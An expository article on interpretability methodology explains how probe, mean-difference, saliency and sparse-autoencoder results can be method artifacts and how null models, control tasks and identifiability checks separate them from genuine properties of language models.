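# Telling properties of an interpretability method apart from properties of the model

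## What does it mean for a finding to come from the method?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that uses numbers called weights, which are set during training. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes down how the trained network solves its task. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by examining the numbers inside the network while it runs. They hope this knowledge will make it easier to detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

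Some results from interpretability methods look like discoveries about a network but follow from the algebra or statistics of the method. The method would produce the same results for almost any network.

### The basic tools

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a vector for that token, called an activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long.

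In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether LLaMA-2 models represent truth as a direction. They gave the models simple sentences that were plainly true ("The city of Tokyo is in Japan") or plainly false ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and recorded the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each sentence. A direction is a vector $\theta$ in activation space that stands for a concept, and the score $\theta\cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$. The idea that models store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law.

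Two methods are commonly used to find a direction from labelled sentences. The first is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label, here true or false, from the activation. The name comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which notes that probes measure only how linearly separable the classes are at a layer. The second method needs no training. It takes the mean-difference direction, which is the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones, $\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$. The two methods can give different directions on the same data.

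A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network, trained without labels, that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, $h\approx z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots$, with most of the coefficients $z_i$ at zero. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i|z_i|$. Each unit of the SAE, together with its dictionary vector, is called a latent. A researcher reads the sentences on which a latent is most active and gives it a label, such as "false claims about geography". Papers often call latents "features", but the distinction matters here. Strictly, a feature is a variable that the model itself represents, and a latent may or may not match one.

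Other tools change the activations instead of reading them. A researcher can add a steering vector $v$ during a run, replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, to shift the output in a particular way. Marks and Tegmark similarly intervened along their directions and got the models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Concept erasure edits the activations until a chosen class of classifiers, usually linear ones, can no longer detect a concept in them.

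### A counterfactual test

A result is a method artifact if the pipeline would have returned the same result even if the claim about the model were false. The pipeline must include everything between the model and the conclusion: the choice of sentences, the fitting procedure, and the person who looks at the output and names it.

The mean-difference direction gives a very small example. Suppose someone computes $\theta$ from a set of sentences and then observes that, in that same set, true sentences score higher along $\theta$ than false ones on average. The gap between the two average scores is

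$$\theta\cdot\mu^{+}-\theta\cdot\mu^{-}=\|\theta\|^{2},$$

which is positive unless the two averages coincide exactly. Now throw away the labels, toss a coin for each sentence, and call the heads "true". The gap is still positive. So the observation is no evidence whatever of a truth direction. The case that Marks and Tegmark make rests on other things, such as whether a direction from one set of sentences also sorts a different set, and the algebra does not guarantee that.

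An artifact is always an artifact relative to a claim. High probe accuracy on new sentences is perfectly good evidence that the two classes are linearly separable at that layer. It may be poor evidence that the model makes any use of the difference. The test also comes in degrees, which Bayes' rule makes explicit. For a claim $C$ and a result $R$,

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\neg C\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid\neg C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}.$$

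A finding is a pure artifact when the first factor on the right equals one, so the result does not change the odds.

In practice, $P(R\mid\neg C)$ is the hard term to estimate, because a claim can be false in many ways. Researchers therefore run the whole pipeline on a null model, which is a system or dataset that lacks the claimed structure but otherwise matches the real one. The best-known example in neuroscience is a dead salmon scanned with fMRI.

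### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The usual analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference between task and rest. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling.

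In the full article, Bennett and colleagues report showing the salmon 48 photographs in under six minutes. With a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and a minimum cluster size of three voxels, their analysis found an "active" cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column.

The error was a narrow one, a failure to correct for the number of tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, and 130,000 tests of pure noise at a threshold of one in a thousand yield about 130 false positives on average. Every major software package included standard corrections for this, and applying two of them left no active voxels, even at much relaxed thresholds. Yet 67 of the 260 relevant fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 reported no such correction.

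The study's conclusion was that noise can produce spurious results when nobody corrects for multiple testing, not that fMRI fails or that human brains do not respond to photographs of faces. The study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

### The saliency-map sanity check

Machine learning had a similar case in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Researchers had often judged such maps by eye, and a method seemed to work if its maps highlighted the object being classified, such as a bird.

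Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned, so a map that depends on learning should change. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random.

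Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible, but the rank correlation between the old and new maps, computed with the signs included, dropped to about zero almost immediately. The method roughly multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

A second test used networks trained to memorise shuffled training labels. For a handwritten zero, the Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as positively relevant. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar images.

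Adebayo and colleagues state the general lesson in terms of invariances. Every explanation method gives the same output under some changes to the model or data. If one of those changes destroys what the explanation is supposed to describe, the method is unsuitable for explaining it.

Later work made the verdicts on particular methods less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. In its experiment, each picture contained a digit and a shape, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how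 the weights are randomised.

The replies seem right about the verdicts, but the logic of the test still holds. In a photograph with one central object, a map of edges and a map of what the classifier relies on may look much the same, so the comparison has little difference to detect. A pass or fail therefore applies to the whole pipeline, including the images.

### Four ways to go wrong

The salmon and the saliency maps failed for different reasons. Méloux and co-authors' *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of saliency methods, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses giving plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It sorts the underlying problems into four kinds, which the examples below illustrate using the true and false sentences.

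| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Noise, a small sample or an uncorrected batch of tests produces the result | Someone tests 5,000 coordinates of the activation for correlation with truth at p < 0.05 and reports the 250 or so that pass by chance |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Someone fits a single straight direction to a concept that the model stores along a curve |
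| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A direction for "true" and a direction for "probable text" sort the same sentences equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not the one that the claim is about | A probe reads truth from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the model uses truth to choose its answer |

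The salmon result was an estimation error, and a standard correction removed it. Guided Backpropagation's problem was a mismatch between what its maps showed and how people interpreted them. The maps largely tracked edges in the image, but people took them as evidence of what the network had learned. A similar correction would not have helped, because the maps were already stable and had little noise. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes a similar result in language models, where a technique for inferring semantic properties scored well even on random or corrupted inputs.

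For methods that score the importance of inputs, *Null importance* (2026) separates the null that a method targets, meaning the kind of irrelevance a score of zero is supposed to express, from the null that a score of zero actually establishes. Comparing the two can reveal a mismatch that more data would not fix, because more data only makes the score more precise.

Ordinary statistical care addresses estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability is harder to address, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as the most fundamental of the four problems.

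### Identifiability

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of data. By extension, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence, ignoring trivial differences such as the order in which an SAE lists its latents.

The same paper gives a minimal example. A network receives one input bit, $X$. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is $Y=A\text{ or }B$, so $Y$ always equals $X$. A common test keeps the units named in an explanation, sets all the others to zero, and checks whether the output stays the same. In this network, the output is still $X$ when either unit is set to zero and the other is kept. So "the network computes $Y$ from $A$" and "the network computes $Y$ from $B$" both pass the test with no error.

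We can test the explanations by forcing each unit to a value. With $X=0$ and $A$ forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only $A$ in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both units is left. More inputs of the same kind would not separate the two single-unit explanations. A preference for simpler explanations would not either, because the two are equally simple and swapping the names of the units leaves the network unchanged.

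Slightly larger networks have far more competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every sub-network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways. This gives roughly 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

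It is unclear how far this carries over to large language models. The count fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, and real models learn a great many. They also discuss, with some sympathy, the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is reasonable for someone who wants a working tool, but it does not support a claim to have found *the* algorithm that the network runs.

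The true and false sentences raise the same problem in a milder form. Marks and Tegmark found that, in their set of sentences about which country a city is in, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. A direction that tracks probable text would do nearly as well on that set as one that tracks truth. When they inserted "not" in every sentence, the correlation became −0.63, so a direction that sorts both sets correctly is unlikely to be tracking probability alone. Negating the sentences serves the same purpose as forcing $A$ to 1 in the small network.

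### What an artifact leaves open

An artifact is not evidence for or against the structure it appears to show, so the model may still have that structure. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms for everybody is no evidence about anyone's weight, though some of the people who step on it do weigh 70 kilograms. In Bayes' rule above, an artifact contributes a factor of one, which leaves the odds of the claim unchanged.

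Even if a probe's result is an artifact, other evidence may support the claim that a model has a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements. The toy model learns to separate true from false linearly because doing so improves its predictions of later tokens. This is a reason to expect truth directions that does not depend on any one probe in any one large model. The claim that a model has *no* truth direction also needs evidence, from a method that would have found the direction if it were there.

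## What does a probe find when there is nothing to find?

A linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network it is applied to. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it can often fit any labels for purely geometric reasons.

### Cover's count

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a plane through the origin can split $p$ points in $N$ dimensions into two classes. There are $2^p$ possible labellings. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then the number of labellings that a plane can separate is

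$$C(p,N)=2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points that a plane can separate extends to the new point in one or two ways. It extends in two ways if some separating plane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of that plane puts the point on either side. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ labellings extend in two ways, and $C(p+1,N)=C(p,N)+C(p,N-1)$. Repeating this step gives the sum.

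An offset term in the probe counts as one more dimension, so $N=3$ for the four corners of a square. By the formula, the probe can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the XOR patterns, in which opposite corners share a label.

When $p\le N$ the formula gives $2^p$, which is the total number of possible labellings, so a linear probe can fit any of them. For 3,000 sentences and a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a perfect probe needs a vector $\theta$ with $\theta\cdot h_i=1$ for each sentence labelled true and $\theta\cdot h_i=-1$ for each one labelled false. These are 3,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and they always have a solution if the activations are linearly independent. The probe can then reach 100% accuracy on these sentences even if their labels were chosen by coin toss.

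The guarantee stops at 4,096 points, but a plane can still separate about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 points. The share falls to exactly half at 8,192 points and to about 1% at 8,400.

Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and prove that a plane can then separate fewer labellings. If the 3,000 activations spanned exactly 500 dimensions, almost no coin-toss labelling would be separable. But even slight variation in the other directions makes the points independent again, and a probe with no penalty on its weights can use that variation to separate them.

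### What held-out accuracy rules out

The usual remedy is to score the probe on sentences left out of its training data, which detects memorisation. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a plane that fits 3,000 of them perfectly will get about half of the next thousand right.

A probe's training and test sets should not have questions in common. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. They kept all the activations for a question on the same side of the split because activations from one chain of reasoning closely resemble each other. Otherwise a probe could identify a test question from its activations and output the label it had learned for that question.

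High accuracy on held-out sentences doesn't rule out that the probe relies on information that was already in the input. Suppose a network only gives each word its own random vector, and a probe is trained to tell nouns from verbs. Cover's result now applies to words instead of sentences. If there are enough dimensions, a plane can separate the words however they are labeled. New sentences consist mostly of words from the training set, so the probe will score well on them even though the network has learned nothing about grammar.

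### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in this way. They worked with ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, and with part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout. A probe can do well on new sentences only by identifying each word and recalling its arbitrary tag. They defined selectivity as

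$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

These are their results on ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

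All four probes have similar accuracy on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe can also learn an almost entirely arbitrary tagging, so its 97.3 accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowered real-task accuracy by 0.1 points and control-task accuracy by 12.2 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help here.

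Each word must keep the same random tag everywhere it occurs. Barez and colleagues, who still present control tasks as a baseline in 2026, describe them more loosely as random labels assigned to inputs. If every occurrence got a new random tag, no probe could do better on new text than guessing the most common tag, and the control would not detect word lookup.

Selectivity also has a weakness in that it depends on both the probe and the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags and was the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had pointed the opposite way. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. The tags are random, but each word always gets the same tag, and the representation contains the word. High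 control accuracy may therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that word identity is easy to read at that layer. Hewitt and Liang rely on the second interpretation when they compare layers. Selectivity is safest for comparing probes on one representation or representations under one probe.

### Sentiment in a random network

A more direct check is to use a model that has not been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with a demonstration on BERT, another early language model, with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model and averages the activations over each sentence. Some principal components of these activations correlate with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05, though these correlations would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a linear probe also predicts sentiment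 above chance on held-out sentences.

The probe probably works because it can assign a weight to each word. At the input of a random network, the averaged activation is roughly $\sum_w f_w e_w$, where $f_w$ is the share of the sentence taken up by word $w$ and $e_w$ is that word's random vector. The probe's score is then $\sum_w f_w\,(\theta\cdot e_w)$, so word $w$ has weight $\theta\cdot e_w$. Training $\theta$ produces a crude list of good and bad words, and the weight learned for "terrible" also applies in new reviews. The random layers distort the information about word counts but don't remove it.

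The paper's appendix turns this into a formal test. Choose a statistic $T$, such as held-out accuracy. Compute it for the trained network, then run the same pipeline on $B$ null models and count how many of them do at least as well. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With $B=20$ random networks, if none scores at least as high as the trained one, $\hat p=1/21\approx0.048$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, $\hat p=2/21\approx0.095$. If the trained network were just another draw from the null family, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would come first by chance with probability 1/21.

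The added 1 counts the trained network itself. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that much published software leaves it out and so overstates significance. With $B=20$, one match would then give 1/20 = 0.05 and pass, so the false positive rate would be 2/21, nearly twice the stated 0.05. Zero matches would give a p-value of zero, which would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that when the null consists of random shuffles of the data, the formula is exact if the shuffles are all distinct and none is equivalent to the original order.

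For the sentiment test, the appendix uses 1,000 sentences, ten-fold cross-validation and 100 random re-initialisations of BERT. Every layer of the trained BERT beats random guessing by a wide margin, but none is statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks does widen towards the later layers. At a threshold of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks equalled or beat the trained one at each layer.

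Part-of-speech probes on 500 sentences clearly beat the random networks only in the middle layers. A third experiment predicts the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160M, a small open language model, represents their names. Its null keeps the trained word embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. The embeddings alone yield an $R^2$ of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. Random layers lower this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raise it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model is about 25 standard deviations above its null. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, but a good part of it is already in the word embeddings.

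These effect sizes distinguish between gaps that the p-values cannot. With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, whether the gap is three standard deviations or 25. That is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction over BERT's twelve layers, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/12 and requires at least 239 null networks. Effect sizes in standard deviations can also be misleading, because a small gap looks enormous if the random networks all score nearly the same.

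### Choosing a null model

A random network is only one possible null. Other nulls preserve and destroy different properties of the real system, so outperforming each one rules out a different explanation.

| Null model | What stays the same | Explanation excluded by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across examples | Activations and label frequencies | The probe scores this well on arbitrary labels |
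| One random label per word | Activations, and a fixed label for each word | The probe has memorised an arbitrary label for each word |
| Labels shuffled within matched groups, for example words of similar frequency | The link between label and group | The probe reads only the matched variable |
| All weights re-randomised | Architecture and inputs | The information was in the input and passes through any such network |
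| Trained embeddings, random layers above | Architecture, inputs and learned word vectors | The information was in the word vectors |
| One block of layers re-initialised | Everything learned elsewhere | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Activations randomly rotated | All lengths and angles | The result would appear along any set of axes |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture and early learning | Early training was enough |

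Some of these pairings of null and statistic are useless. Suppose the null applies a rotation $R$ to the activations. For any probe $\theta$ on the original activations, the probe $R\theta$ on the rotated ones gives identical scores, because $(R\theta)\cdot(Rh)=\theta\cdot h$. The best attainable accuracy of an unregularised linear probe therefore stays the same. The same is true of a probe with a penalty on $\|\theta\|^2$, since rotations preserve length. All 20 null results tie with the observed one, so $\hat p=21/21=1$ whatever the model has learned. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that every affine map that keeps distinct points distinct preserves linear separability.

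*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations as one of the easiest nulls to run. They make sense for a claim about particular coordinates, such as that a single neuron tracks sentiment. They can't test a linear probe's accuracy, because a null has to be able to change the statistic, and rotating the activations leaves that accuracy the same.

A shuffled null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that take points in space and time as input and are trained to solve the equations of physics. Even an untrained network computes smooth functions, while shuffling a physical quantity across the grid destroys its smoothness. Every smooth quantity in the data therefore beat its shuffled version by more than five standard deviations, so the paper rejects shuffling as a null for these networks.

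*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) intervenes along a fitted direction, measures the effect on a readout, and compares that effect with two nulls. One null is a random direction with the same covariance as the activations. The other repeats the whole fitting procedure on shuffled labels. The shuffle was stricter in this case, and only it distinguished real effects from spurious ones. A null's strictness depends on the data and on how much of the pipeline it repeats, so it is hard to rank nulls by name alone.

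One cautious response is to test against several nulls. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) starts by shuffling features and works up to shuffling labels only among gene pairs with similar co-expression and similar numbers of neighbours. Many signals that looked convincing against the weaker nulls disappeared against the stronger ones. Its strictest test requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null family.

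### Matched controls in practice

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of this, though its main subject is when, during training, a model comes to represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the final activation was close to perfect by step 512 of 143,000, while the model's choice between the two verbs was still at chance.

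Cover's result applies here because the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the simplest set has 320 sentences, so a plane could separate the sentences under practically any labelling. He and colleagues kept sentences with the same noun on the same side of the split and added several controls. A probe on random Gaussian numbers of the same shape stayed near chance on held-out sentences, which rules out overfitting. A probe given only a list of the words in the prompt also stayed near chance, which rules out simple word lookup. A probe on the untrained network gave the baseline. With shuffled labels, accuracy was below 56%.

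A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for that token. He and colleagues also used matched labels when testing whether these vectors come to separate 35 categories from the dictionary WordNet, such as nouns for animals. Words in one category may also have similar metadata, such as frequency or length, and a probe could detect that instead of the category. One control therefore probed the metadata alone, another used random sets of tokens with matching metadata, and a third shuffled the category labels only among tokens with similar metadata.

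The metadata alone predicted some categories well early in training. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy of the real probe rose from 0.499 before training (chance is 0.5) to 0.874 at the end. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both the matched sets and the matched shuffles, and by step 1,000 all of them did. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split lowered the final median to 0.841. These checks provide much better evidence of learned word categories than comparing 0.874 with chance. They don't show whether the model uses the categories, which is the mismatch between measurement and claim described earlier.

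### Is a random network too weak a null?

A common complaint about using random networks as a baseline is that they are too easy to beat. Training changes the scale of the activations, their correlations and much else. A network that had learned only which words tend to occur together would probably pass this test, so passing is weak evidence for a claim such as "the model contains a map of the world". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls this "a low bar".

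The sentiment probes on BERT beat random guessing at every layer but did not beat this baseline, even if it is low. A weak baseline can be improved by making the comparison network more like the model being studied. The place-name experiment did this by keeping the trained embeddings. *PhysSAE* goes further and compares each network with both untrained networks and networks of the same design trained on other equations. The networks trained on other equations have learned plenty of physics, so a result that beats them is more specific to the equation in question.

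A random network can also be too *strong* a null, though this problem gets less attention. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained recurrent layer running on ELMo's own word vectors. Linear probes tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy on the trained layer and 96.3% on the untrained one. On random tags, the same probes scored about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the untrained one, so word identity was harder to read from the trained layer. To tag parts of speech as accurately there, the probe must have relied more on something else, plausibly grammatical information that ELMo had drawn from context. Similar part-of-speech accuracy can therefore hide what the trained layer learned.

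Likewise, BERT may still represent sentiment even though its probes only matched those on random networks. A better experiment would use sentences where word counts help little, such as "not good, just long" and "not long, just good".

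## Is there a single truth direction in a language model?

Word counts are less useful for telling true statements from false ones than for classifying film reviews, because true and false statements can consist of the same words. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the random-network check on statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. All four of their probes scored 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. The test covered only one random network and one topic, but the gap is close to the largest possible. Training made truth, or something correlated with it in these statements, detectable by a linear probe.

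It is harder to tell whether the model stores this information in a single direction, because the usual methods return a single direction however the model stores it.

### One direction by construction

A mean difference is a single vector by definition. Logistic regression on a yes/no label also returns one vector, the $\theta$ in its score $\theta\cdot h+b$, so neither method can return two directions or none.

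Suppose a model stores truth about geography along $u_1$ and truth about arithmetic along a perpendicular direction $u_2$. Given equal numbers of statements on each topic, the mean difference points along $u_1+u_2$ and separates true from false statements on both topics. The method therefore returns one truth direction, although the model has two.

The same problem affects some attempts to count dimensions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studies fourteen models using pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. For 45 pairs of familiar facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.938, against 0.989 for a logistic probe. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the scores were 0.638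 and 0.841. Vicidomini interprets the gap as a sign that truth takes up more than one dimension. But the logistic probe also scores sentences along a single vector, so the gap only shows that one vector separates true from false sentences better than another.

The gap also depends on whether the sentence ends with a full stop. Vicidomini read the activations at the final full stop. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word ("star" or "planet"), and the average gap over six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional in every model, which Vicidomini attributes to the identity of the answer word.

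In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the signal for correct answers in eleven models as having two to eight dimensions. They used partial least squares, which picks out directions one at a time by their covariance with the label, and trained a linear probe on the first $k$ directions. The probes did best with $k$ between 2 and 8. For a yes/no label, however, the first direction is the difference between the two class means, and the later ones let the probe tilt away from it. The best $k$ is therefore the number of steps the method needs to build one good direction.

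### Why good directions can disagree

Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which tilting helps. Let the activation be $h=\pm t+uf$, with a plus sign for true statements, where $t$ is the truth direction, $f$ is the direction of an unrelated feature, and $u$ is the amount of that feature in the statement. Both $t$ and $f$ are unit vectors, and $t\cdot f=0.6$.

The mean difference points along $t$ and gives the score $\pm1+0.6u$, which has the wrong sign whenever the unrelated feature is strong enough. The vector $w=(t-0.6f)/0.8$ is perpendicular to $f$ and gives $\pm0.8$, which always has the right sign. The cosine between $w$ and $t$ is 0.8, but it would be only 0.1 if $t\cdot f$ were 0.995.

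The covariance-corrected mean difference makes this adjustment automatically. It is

$$\theta=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prefer the plain mean difference as an estimate of the feature itself, because logistic regression also tilts away from $t$. The two vectors answer different questions: $t$ is how true and false statements differ, and $w$ is the best way to tell them apart.

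In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, and trained probes to predict which side the model would follow. The average absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and its corrected form, 0.069 between the mean difference and a logistic probe, and 0.296 between the corrected form and the logistic probe. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

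The model could represent the outcome only once and still produce these low cosines, either because other features interfere or because of noise in estimating the covariance matrix, which has over eight million distinct entries. The probes also differed in balanced accuracy, which at their best layers was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for the logistic probe and 0.97 for the corrected form. A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the style and order of the instructions reached 0.80, so the mean difference hardly improved on it.

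Directions can also differ in ways that don't affect any score. If activations barely vary along some vector, adding that vector to a probe changes its cosine with other probes but not its classifications. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their activations, with 8,192 coordinates, have fewer than 100 effective dimensions. They therefore compare probes with a cosine weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

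$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\theta_A^\top\Sigma\,\theta_B}{\sqrt{\theta_A^\top\Sigma\,\theta_A}\sqrt{\theta_B^\top\Sigma\,\theta_B}}.$$

The weighted cosine predicts almost perfectly how well a probe from one domain works in another ($R^2=0.98$, against 0.56 for the plain cosine). Much of that success follows from algebra, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly and the other's scores correlate strongly with its scores, the other must classify them well too. Ying and colleagues also ran simulations on five artificial data distributions, and $R^2$ was at least 0.95 for all five. The weighted cosine is the better way to compare probes, but its predictive success is weak evidence about language models.

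### Contrast-consistent search

All these methods need labels, and people may be unable to label the questions that matter most. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses logical consistency instead. Each yes/no question $q$ becomes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the first kind and the average "No" activation from the second removes most of the effect of the final word. A linear probe followed by a sigmoid then gives each statement a probability $p$ of being true. Training minimises the average of

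$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt of one model, UnifiedQA. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that CCS finds truth because few other features in a language model would satisfy the consistency condition.

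Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss. For example, let $h(q)=1$ if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$, where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the question answered "yes" and "no". The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero.

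Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem starts with any trained probe and any other way of sorting the questions. Wherever the two disagree, the construction replaces the probe's output $p$ with $1-p$ for both statements. The new probe sorts the questions in the other way, and its loss is exactly the same as long as the loss function treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, as the corrected version they use does.

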